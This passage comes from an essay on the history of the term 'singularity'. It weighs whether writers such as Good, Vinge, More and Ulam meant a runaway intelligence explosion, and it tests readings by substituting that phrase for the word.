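Early authors who expected superhuman machines may have left out the explosion because they thought it was obvious that those machines would build better ones. Good had described the explosion in 1965, and Vinge quoted him at length in 1993, so readers of either could have known about it.

Some authors probably had a runaway in mind without saying so, and other evidence can help identify them. The same person may describe a runaway in another text from those years, or the passage may contain a claim that is hard to explain without one, such as a prediction that the world will be unrecognizable a day after the first superhuman machine. A prediction only that people will lose track of events isn't enough, because ordinary progress could have that effect if it were fast enough.

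A writer may know the argument for an intelligence explosion without expecting one, or expect one without making it part of what "singularity" means. Max More knew the argument well in 1998 and doubted it. Vinge expected a runaway, but he was willing to call a transition that took a century or more a singularity.

Replacing "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" also helps show which sense a text uses. The meaning of MacLeod's lines barely changes. Stiegler's character would be giving a false definition, because an intelligence explosion is not a time when technical change overwhelms people. Vinge's comparison in *Omni* with the impenetrable centre of a black hole would no longer make sense, since an explosion doesn't block the view. Ulam's sentence would now refer to thinking machines, which he doesn't mention.

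The *Science Fiction Eye* joke still works after the change, because people who expected an intelligence explosion might also think it pointless to go into microelectronics. The objection therefore has some force in this case, and the rest of the article might show which sense it uses.
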